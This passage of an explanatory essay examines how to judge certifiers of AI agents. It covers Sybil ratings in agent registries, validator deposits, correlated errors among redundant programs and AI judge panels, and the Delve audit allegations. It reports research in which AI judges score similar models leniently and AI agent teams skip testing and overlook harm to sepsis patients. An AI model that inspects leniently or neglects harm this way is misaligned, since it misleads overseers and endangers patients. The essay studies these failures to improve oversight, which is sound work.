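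A new account can't pay transaction fees until somebody funds it, so Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by tracing each reviewer to the account that had first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, including cases where the money had crossed from one network to another.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
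| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no unflagged feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Accounts with the same funder may have different owners. A company might fund accounts for its genuine customers so they can leave reviews, and this method would flag them all. It would also miss an attacker who funded each account from a separate source.

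But the largest groups are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These ratings made up about three quarters of all feedback on that network, and 73% of them were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. The shared-funder test leaves out money that comes from contracts, so it can miss groups like this.

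The damage on Ethereum looks smaller, but it affects the agents that somebody might hire. Of the rated agents there with a valid file and a service, 81% had flagged feedback. Among those that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points. On BSC, removing flagged ratings mostly raised scores, probably because so many of the ratings were 70s. These ratings look more like automatic filler than inflated praise.

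Sybils hardly need to work together, because the registry summarizes ratings as a plain average and accepts values far outside 0 to 100. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero. Limiting ratings to that range would slow cheating but not stop it. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 with ten more ratings of 100, for less than three cents on Base, and the median agent in the study would need only one more rating.

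The standard warns against using the unfiltered average, and its summary function requires callers to specify whose feedback to include. Cheng and Friedman's result supports this precaution, since an average over everybody is symmetric. But the standard leaves finding good reviewers to reputation services that, according to Xiong and colleagues, don't exist yet. Filtering by topic doesn't help much either, because reviewers use the same label for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100.

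More feedback has since arrived, but it still comes from few addresses. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 527,270 feedback records on 26 networks on 3 August 2026, 79% of them on Base. In a revised version of *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted 505,567 on 16 networks up to 1 September, from 21,872 addresses. All the feedback on the Gnosis network came from one address. Totals depend on the source. Jin and colleagues found fewer than half as many records on BSC in August as Xiong and colleagues had found in May. Around the end of November, ASPERN, a commercial tracker, attributed 34% of 911,582 ratings to ten addresses. It also found that 92% of rated agents had exactly one rater, so most had no second rater to weigh against the first.

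Most agents don't have even one certifier. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that 95% of the agents on Ethereum had no client feedback by 9 June, and that agents rarely rated each other. Commenters reasonably replied that much of the activity may not appear on the ledger, but a purchasing agent can't use records it can't see.

### What validators did with theirs

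All those ratings came from clients. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on any main network during their study. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed the registry only on test networks, where no real money is at stake. In September, Singh reported that its developers had withdrawn it to rework with specialists in secure hardware, and that it was still not on the official main networks.

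The registries have not yet tested certifiers weighted by reputation. Validators might be more reliable than clients, since there would be fewer of them and a relying party could list the ones it accepts. But an agent's owner may name any address as a validator, including a second account of its own. The average score from all validators would therefore be about as easy to fake as the average from all clients.

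### Receipts

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. Reviewers can already attach a proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of them, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents normally use.

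Since the payments are on a public ledger, software could check that the reviewer paid the agent before rating it. That would exclude fake ratings from reviewers who never paid. But a supplier can buy from itself, sending $100 from an invented client to its own agent, and lose only the transaction fee. If a marketplace kept 5% of every sale, that fake rating would cost the supplier another $5, but honest clients would have to pay the 5% too.

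Requiring a payment would also silence some of the clients with the most to report. The manufacturer has to share its drawings to get a quote. If the supplier's agent leaks them and the manufacturer never places an order, it has no receipt, so it can't warn anybody.

### Deposits

With staking, a validator locks up money that it loses if others show that it gave a false attestation. On the discussion page for *ERC-8004*, AgentChain's builders describe a version for computing jobs. A worker puts down a deposit and publishes a result, which anyone may challenge for at least 24 hours. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one step of the program, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. The contract checks that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit to the winner. AgentBond, another project on that page, has three reviewers compare the client's request with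 the agent's script and output, and accepts the verdict of any two who agree. Both projects describe deployments on test networks.

Narrowing a dispute to one step works if the program always gives the same output for the same input. A language model may not, and no calculation can settle whether an agent deleted some drawings. Somebody has to judge such disputes, and that judge can be mistaken or take a bribe.

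A deposit deters lying less than its size suggests. Suppose a validator has staked $100,000, and there is a 10% chance that anyone proves a given attestation false. Its expected loss from lying once is $10,000, so a larger bribe would tempt it unless it also valued its future business. The same deposit may also back many attestations at once. If 50 suppliers each offered $3,000 for a false one, the validator would collect $150,000 and profit even if it was certain to lose its whole stake.

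Larger deposits would fix this, but they keep out newcomers. If capital costs a validator 8% a year, a $100,000 deposit costs it $8,000 a year, even if it earns nothing. A large firm can spread that over thousands of attestations, while a new one might have only ten customers. Penalties for honest mistakes also deter validators. If an honest validator inspects 1,000 agents, 100 of them bad, and passes 10% of the bad ones, it will wrongly accept ten. If it loses a large part of its deposit each time, it will start to refuse every doubtful agent or leave the business.

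Shen and colleagues suggest requiring deposits for registering agents as well, or proof that each rater is a distinct person. They warn that different kinds of inflation need different remedies. On BSC, nearly 265,000 addresses registered about 1.2 agents each, so limiting the number of agents per address would have little effect. On Avalanche, 54 addresses registered an average of 33.5 agents each, and proof of personhood wouldn't stop one real person from registering that many. They think registration fees wouldn't either, but that seems doubtful if the fee applies to every agent.

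### Reputations worth spending

The manufacturer could start with a few certifiers it knows and base other certifiers' reputations on whom they vouch for, which costs much less than requiring deposits. But a new certifier would have no reputation, however good its tests were, until an established one vouched for it, and established certifiers have little reason to help a competitor. A file-sharing network can try a few unknown users because a bad song does little harm. The manufacturer could similarly try new certifiers on orders for printer paper before relying on them for drawings.

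A patient fraudster can also earn a high weight by inspecting printer-paper suppliers honestly for two years, then sell one false attestation for a valuable deal. Reputation deters this only while the certifier's future profits are worth more than the bribe. If a certifier earns $50,000 a year and discounts future profits at 10%, its reputation is worth about $500,000. One that plans to close next year has only $50,000 to lose. Giving reputation more influence over the weights makes a good reputation more valuable to keep, but also increases the damage a trusted certifier can do with one false attestation.

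Owners can also sell reputations. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that anyone can buy, and its feedback comes with it, so Singh advises checking for changes of ownership before trusting an old record. The ledger shows transfers of the token, but not when somebody buys the company that holds it or pays the owner for a copy of the secret key.

### Failures that leave no record

Reputation works best when failures are frequent, obvious and minor. A client soon notices if the printer paper doesn't arrive. Leaks of drawings are rare, serious and easy to miss, so a certifier that never tests for them could have a perfect record for years.

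Suppose an agent leaks the customer's drawings in one of every hundred deals. Even if every victim found out and reported it, the agent would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 deals without a report. If victims traced only one leak in ten to the agent, it would have the same chance of getting through 3,000. Few suppliers of metal brackets will ever complete that many deals, and even fewer will do so without changing the model behind their agent.

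Relying parties could create the missing records by sending certifiers agents with known faults. If a group of manufacturers secretly submitted 30 agents that kept copies of drawings, a certifier with a 10% false acceptance rate would pass about three, and one that approved every applicant would pass all 30. The manufacturers could then weight each certifier by how it handled bad agents, before any customer had lost anything. They would have to build new faulty agents regularly, pay for the inspections, and make sure that no certifier could tell the planted agents from real applicants.

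## Panels of AI inspectors and how often they err together

Thirty planted agents would show how often each certifier errs. A relying party that uses several certifiers also needs to know how often they err about the same agents. Researchers have studied that question for much longer in software. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, then taken the majority result. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two programs both fail on only one input in a million.

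### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already come through several million tests.

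The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 that independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some pairs were especially likely to fail together. One program from California failed in only 97 cases, and one program from Virginia also failed in 94 of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together.

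Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. The program had to check whether three radar points lay on a straight line, which can be done by calculating the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. The students hadn't copied each other, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused the mistakes. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

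Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Caution was reasonable, because most of the students had little professional experience and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. But the student with the most experience of this kind of system also made several of the same mistakes as others.

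Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that extra programs still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. When Knight and Leveson tried every possible group of three programs with a two-out-of-three vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. With independent failures, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Some groups of three were also worse than some single programs, so a buyer who got one group couldn't count on the average.

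### Some agents are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how people who never communicate could still fail together. They gave each input a difficulty, which is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, then:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

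The variance measures how much difficulty differs across inputs. It can't be negative, so on average, assuming independence can only make a pair look better than it is.

The same formula applies to certifiers, with bad agents as the inputs. Suppose half of all bad agents keep every document they receive, and every certifier's tests catch them. The other half copy only drawings that look valuable, and each certifier passes 20% of those agents. Each certifier then passes 10% of bad agents overall, as in the earlier examples. With two certifiers, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the selective agents get past both, which is 2% of all bad agents. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 1%.

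The formula also gives 2%. The average difficulty is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. Each kind of agent has a difficulty of either 0 or 0.2, both 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The square and the variance add up to 0.02. If three certifiers all have to attest, 0.4% of bad agents get in, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent.

The certifiers' errors in this example are correlated because the relying party doesn't know which kind of agent it is dealing with. If one certifier has passed a bad agent, the agent must be a selective one, so the chance that the next certifier passes it too is 20% instead of 10%. This happens even though no certifier influences another, and it doesn't require a shared test suite or supplier. Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely.

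### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that using different methods can reduce coincident failures. Eckhardt and Lee had assumed that everyone works in the same general way. If two certifiers use different methods, each method has its own hard cases, and the covariance between how hard cases are for each method replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance is negative when the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

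Suppose the agents that keep everything do so with a program they download while running, so their own code looks clean. A certifier that reads code might pass 20% of those agents but would always notice the rule a selective agent uses to pick out valuable drawings. Its overall error rate is 10%, the same as that of a certifier that runs tests, but no bad agent gets past both, which is better than if their errors were independent.

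Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming such luck in a real project, but they think different methods will usually have at least somewhat different hard cases. Littlewood and Miller showed that when every certifier must approve, it is best to divide the certifiers as evenly as possible among equally good methods. With five certifiers and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one.

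They found no such simple result for two-out-of-three rules, where using different methods can even let in more bad agents. Suppose three kinds of bad agent, A, B and C, each make up 5% of all bad agents. One certifier passes kinds A and B, another passes B and C, and the last passes A and C, so each passes 10% of bad agents. Every agent of these three kinds gets two approvals, so the two-out-of-three rule lets in 15% of bad agents. Three identical certifiers that each passed 10% would have let in only 10%. Requiring all three approvals would keep out all of these agents but would also turn away more good ones.

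Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch mistakes in the requirements. Certifiers that never communicate may likewise stay different, but they can't warn each other about a new trick.

### What AI models get wrong together

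AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this again. AI inspectors also make second opinions cheap. A certifier could have several models read an agent's logs, paying for each reading, and a relying party could choose certifiers that use models from different companies. How much this helps depends on how different the models are.

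*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

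In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions on a leaderboard, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A relying party that picked them for their different makers would have received nearly the same judgments from both.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000 on a hard multiple-choice test. The models didn't always choose the same wrong answer, and a user who sees them disagree at least has a warning. Certifiers that all misjudge a bad agent give the user no such warning, because they all make the same mistake of passing it.

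Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the supplier's agent and a certifier's AI inspector run on similar models, the inspector may therefore be too lenient, even if nobody has bribed the certifier. The manufacturer could ask each certifier which model its inspector uses, and give less weight to its attestation if that model is similar to the agent's.

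### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the value of a panel of nine AI judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority's label as correct. By that standard, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

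Kohli then calculated the correlation between each two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

Here k is the number of judges. Averaging k independent votes cuts the random variation of a single vote to 1/k. If the votes are correlated, the average varies 1 + (k − 1) × correlation times as much as that, so the panel steadies the result only as much as a smaller number of independent votes would. For this panel:

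9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes stays below 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however large the panel is. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and the other four together add only 0.22.

The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. If the judges had erred independently, about one unanimous verdict in 5,000 would have been wrong, instead of one in 11. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but with independent errors the expected number is less than one.

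Kohli ran the main test on MNLI and repeated it on another collection of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choosing the better explanation for a story (AlphaNLI), and on choosing the better of two AI answers (RewardBench).

| | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
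| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. That comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify the best judge, and a relying party wouldn't have them. A panel still protects against accidentally picking the worst judge.

Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation between two judges from the same developer was only 0.047 higher than between two from different developers, and the three most similar pairs were all from different developers. Claude and Gemini were the most similar, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven developers, the effective number fell to 1.93. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors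 more alike.

Suppose two AI inspectors each pass 10% of bad agents and their errors have a correlation of 0.391. Then 0.01 + 0.391 × 0.09 = 4.5% of bad agents get past both inspectors, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

The effective number of certifiers, however, depends on what it is used for. The three certifiers with a shared fault in the first example had a correlation of about 0.18, for which Kohli's formula gives 2.2 effective certifiers, but under the unanimous rule they let in as many bad agents as 1.7 independent certifiers would. An average correlation is a poor measure of how often all the certifiers fail at once, and those rare cases matter most under a strict rule.

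### Cleverer ways of counting

Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, as a reputation system might, raised the panel's accuracy on the main test only from 72.0% to 72.2%, even though Kohli used correct answers to set the weights. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone, did worse than a simple majority on the same test, at 70.7%. This method can overrate a judge that shares the others' mistakes, because that judge often agrees with them.

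Across all four tasks, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations, which closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Reweighting the votes cannot reveal a problem that all nine judges miss.

People seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But this estimate draws labels at random from the pool for each item, as if the annotators were interchangeable. That keeps the correlation caused by hard items but removes any caused by particular people, such as two colleagues with the same training. The correct answers also came from the same pool of people. Both choices favour the humans, so the real difference may be smaller.

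### How far this carries over to inspection

Judging sentence pairs is very different from inspecting an agent for hidden copying. A safety inspector may have logs, code and test results, and Kohli doesn't claim that the correlations would be the same in tasks such as code review.

Using the majority's label as the truth is also questionable when people disagree. If nine models choose the same defensible minority reading of an ambiguous sentence, Kohli counts nine errors. But this can't fully explain the low effective number, which was still only 2.67 on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. RewardBench, which has fixed answers, gave the lowest figure of the four tasks.

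Kohli also tried to separate shared difficulty from other causes and found that it explained only 7% of the gap on the main test, or 13.5% with a finer measure. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed. An item that is easy for people may be hard for every model, in which case Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would account for more of the gap than Kohli found.

Newer models have since surpassed all nine judges. They make fewer mistakes, but if the trend Kim and Goel found has continued, the mistakes they still make are even more alike. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two types made correlated errors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when they used a lot of effort. The errors stayed correlated when the researchers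 switched to each vendor's better models. Possible reasons include similar training and a tendency to read instructions too literally, but the data couldn't separate them.

### Less work when others are checking

The discussion so far has assumed that every inspector does its best but, as with threshold schemes, a certifier has less reason to work hard when others are checking too. Suppose two certifiers err independently, each catches 90% of bad agents when working alone, and both must approve an agent. If they keep up their standards, 1% of bad agents get in. If each relaxes and catches only 70%, 9% get in, compared with 10% for one careful certifier. If each catches less than about 68%, the two together let in more bad agents than one careful certifier would.

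Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of this when the United States rushed to add guards at nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. Adding guards raises the chance that one secretly works for attackers. Each guard may also leave the job to the others, which Sagan called social shirking, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. A manufacturer could make the managers' mistake by sending its most valuable drawings to any agent with three attestations.

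In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards at 60% each are together 84% effective if they fail independently. Combined effectiveness then falls with each added guard, reaching zero at six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much this result depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the factor is 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size.

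Bunn noted that there was no public data on the strength of these effects, and suggested collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated the problem. In the model, infiltration made extra guards backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made infiltration more harmful. But the size of these effects was an assumption of the model, so the results can't show how large they really are.

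Real cases are hard to interpret. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because its switches were upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that the reviewers missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. That may be right, but nobody can repeat the reviews with fewer people to check.

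### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can repeat the same job with one AI agent or with many. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but they couldn't do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that ran on the same model.

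With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and one and five points for the weakest two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

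Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents' programs than for teams' programs. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so they accounted for 84% of it. They explained much less of the difference on the news task. Another AI model classified the behaviour after being told how each run turned out, which might have biased it, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts.

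Adding specialists, other programmers or the manager as reviewers didn't reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work either. The best approach was to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The written requirements had little effect on testing, but they seem to have made the agents more cautious.

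The experiment used only versions of Claude, and each programmer had one piece of a job. A certifier normally inspects a whole agent and signs its own name to the result, so the experiment is most relevant to certifiers that divide up an inspection, with one checking storage, say, and another checking network traffic. An agent that passes both might still leak drawings through a tool that neither certifier thought was its job to check.

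Putting one certifier in charge of the whole inspection would deal with that, but the relying party would then depend heavily on a single certifier again. It could instead require each certifier to inspect the whole agent and submit its verdict before seeing anyone else's. It could also avoid telling certifiers how many others it had asked. This would be difficult if the attestations are public, as in a log, unless the certifiers publish them all at once.

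### Which differences are worth paying for

Of the ways to keep AI inspectors from making the same errors, using models from different companies has the weakest support. It may still be worthwhile because one company's model can go out of service or be taken over by an attacker. But a relying party shouldn't count three AI inspectors as three independent opinions merely because they come from three companies.

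Combining different inspection methods has better support, at least in theory. Two types of AI judge reading the same material don't seem to be different enough. Two certifiers are more likely to have different blind spots if one tests an agent with realistic bait and the other studies its code, or if one is an AI and the other is a person. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would make the nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2, but leaves open whether panels that mix people and models could lower it that far.

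Separate evidence matters just as much, because two excellent inspectors who read the same doctored log will both be wrong. For much the same reason, aircraft carry instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even this doesn't make failures independent, because the designers of the systems behind the instruments can still find the same things difficult. In the first section's example, though, giving one of three certifiers its own test and evidence cut false acceptances from about 2% to 0.27%.

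A certifier's access limits the methods and evidence it can use. If the supplier lets certifiers only send prompts to its agent, none of them can read the code or see what leaves the computer. None of these experiments varied what the inspectors could see, so the case for wider access rests on reasoning. The manufacturer could still insist that at least one certifier has the code and another watches the agent work on realistic drawings.

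The planted agents would help check whether the certifiers differ. Suppose two certifiers each pass three of the 30. If their errors were independent and all the planted agents were equally hard to catch, the chance that both certifiers passed at least two of the same agents would be about 2%. An overlap that large would be a good reason to replace one of the certifiers.

Showing that a panel very rarely passes bad agents takes far more work. If three certifiers each pass 10% of bad agents, and their errors are independent, a panel that requires all three to approve would pass one bad agent in 1,000. To show with 99% confidence that a real panel does at least that well, the manufacturers would have to send it about 4,600 bad agents and have it reject all of them.

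## The Delve allegations: separate auditors, one source of evidence

Inspectors can make the same mistakes even if each does its own work. Auditors with different names may also not have worked separately. In 2026, a former client alleged this about firms that audited customers of Delve, a startup that helps companies pass security audits.

Delve mainly sells help with SOC 2. A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on whether a company has the security controls it describes, such as background checks and limits on who can log in. A Type II report also covers whether those controls worked over a set period, which was three months for many of Delve's clients.

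### What the former client alleged

In late December 2025, an anonymous email told hundreds of Delve's clients that a company spreadsheet was open to the public. The spreadsheet linked to draft audit reports. In March 2026, a client who had received the email published *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), which analyzed the leaked files and accused the company of writing the auditors' conclusions for them.

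The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver searched them for a sentence about software that scans devices and found it in 493. This shows only that those reports shared some wording. Clients who started from the same template would have that wording in their reports even if every auditor had been thorough. People often misread the figure. For example, Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes 493 reports as nearly identical.

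The findings are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the company's response to security incidents "because there no security incidents", with the same missing verb. All 259 also recorded that no customer had left and that no key person's role had changed significantly. Even if each company had a 95% chance of having no such role change during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be about one in 590,000.

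Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems. The auditor could have rewritten these later, so DeepDelver compared drafts with finished reports for companies including Ziina and Cluely. According to DeepDelver, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature.

DeepDelver also estimated that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients used one of two auditors, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, an international security standard. DeepDelver argues that the two are one operation. A spreadsheet named "Ongoing Accorp audits" contained Gradient's forms, and a director of Gradient allegedly offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000 in total, with the same person managing both. That would be good evidence that the firms work together, but separately owned firms that refer customers to each other could produce similar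 evidence.

### What Delve and the auditors replied

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports or fakes evidence. Delve says its platform collects a client's information, shows it to auditors and gives the client a draft to edit. According to Delve, licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only they issue the final report and opinion. Clients can choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. Delve attributes the shared wording to standard frameworks and to templates the auditors supplied, and calls its ready-made board minutes a starting point for clients to correct.

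Both sides therefore agree that Delve provided drafts, but they disagree about whether the auditors did their own tests before signing. A standard framework can explain why hundreds of companies have the same list of controls, but whether a customer left last month depends on the company. The sentence about customer departures might have been a placeholder, but then the auditor should have replaced it in the final report. Someone with access to the auditors' working papers could probably settle this quickly.

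In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers and conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve removed some audit firms from its network, offered free repeat audits and stopped all automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it selectively in a smear campaign. Even if that is true, the stolen documents could be genuine. DeepDelver reproduces a December email in which Kaushik had already told clients that the exposed file contained links to draft audit reports.

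The auditors have said less on the record. DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026), a consultancy's very hostile account, reports that Accorp publicly denied any affiliation with Delve but doesn't quote the denial. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* names Accorp as the company's current auditor and notes that Accorp is peer-reviewed by the AICPA, the accountants' body that later partnered with AIUC. Scape also maintains that its controls exist whether or not Delve verified them properly. These statements don't contradict each other. Accorp could audit many of Delve's clients without any formal tie to Delve, and a company can have excellent security even if the report about it is worthless.

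Several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rival platforms, Inc. reported. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. On 21 May, Chio, whose own company sells software for checking suppliers, wrote that the allegations remained unproven.

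### LiteLLM

One of Delve's clients was LiteLLM, a gateway that lets a developer's program reach hundreds of AI models. Developers download it up to 3.4 million times a day, according to *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026). TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification.

On 24 March 2026, days after DeepDelver's post, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They had obtained the credentials its maker used to publish software, and the new versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. The versions were removed after about three hours, according to TierZero, or 40 minutes, according to compliancehub.wiki.

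The attack on LiteLLM is only weak evidence that the certificates were false. A SOC 2 report covers particular controls over a past period, and a company that had all of them could still lose a password the next day. Suppose a company with sound controls has a 2% chance of such an attack in a year, and one whose auditor checked nothing has a 4% chance. Somebody who thought the two equally likely before the attack should then raise the probability that the auditor checked nothing from 50% to 67%. Knowing which controls the report described for publishing software, and whether LiteLLM had them, would be much more useful.

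The attack also led to the most significant lawsuit so far. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, lost a large amount of personal data in a breach that it linked to LiteLLM. In April, two plaintiffs sued Mercor, LiteLLM's maker and Delve in a federal court in Texas. According to compliancehub.wiki, the complaint alleges that Delve fabricated LiteLLM's certifications and that Mercor relied on them. The claims are unproven, as the site stresses. Mercor was not Delve's customer, so the case could test how far a compliance firm's liability extends to people it never dealt with.

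LiteLLM has since left Delve and announced that it would seek recertification through Vanta, a competitor. The complaint treats this as an implicit admission that the old certificates were inadequate. But most companies would leave a compliance firm during a scandal, even if their own files were good.

### Questions to ask a certifier

Whatever the courts decide about Delve, certifiers with different names and keys may not be independent. They may have read logs from the same compliance platform, edited the same draft, got the customer through the same referral or answered to the same owner. The attestations don't show these connections, so a relying party has to ask about them.

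IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to check that an auditor designed its own tests, and to ask whether the auditor has business ties to the compliance platform and how many clients it audits a year. The number of clients matters because a firm with two inspectors and 500 clients a year can spend less than one working day on each.

For agents, a relying party could ask every certifier to sign answers to these questions:

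| Question | What to compare between certifiers |
|---|---|
| Who collected the evidence, and did you have your own access to the agent? | Logs or reports from the same source |
| Who designed the tests, and who ran them? | The same test suite or laboratory |
| Who wrote the first draft of your findings, and when? | The same platform or template |
| Who referred the supplier to you, and how much of your income comes from that source? | The same referrer |
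| Who owns or controls you, and what else do they own? | A common owner, or a link to the supplier |
| Which people did the inspection, and who else do they work for? | The same inspectors |
| Which AI models did you use, and for what? | The same model or model developer |

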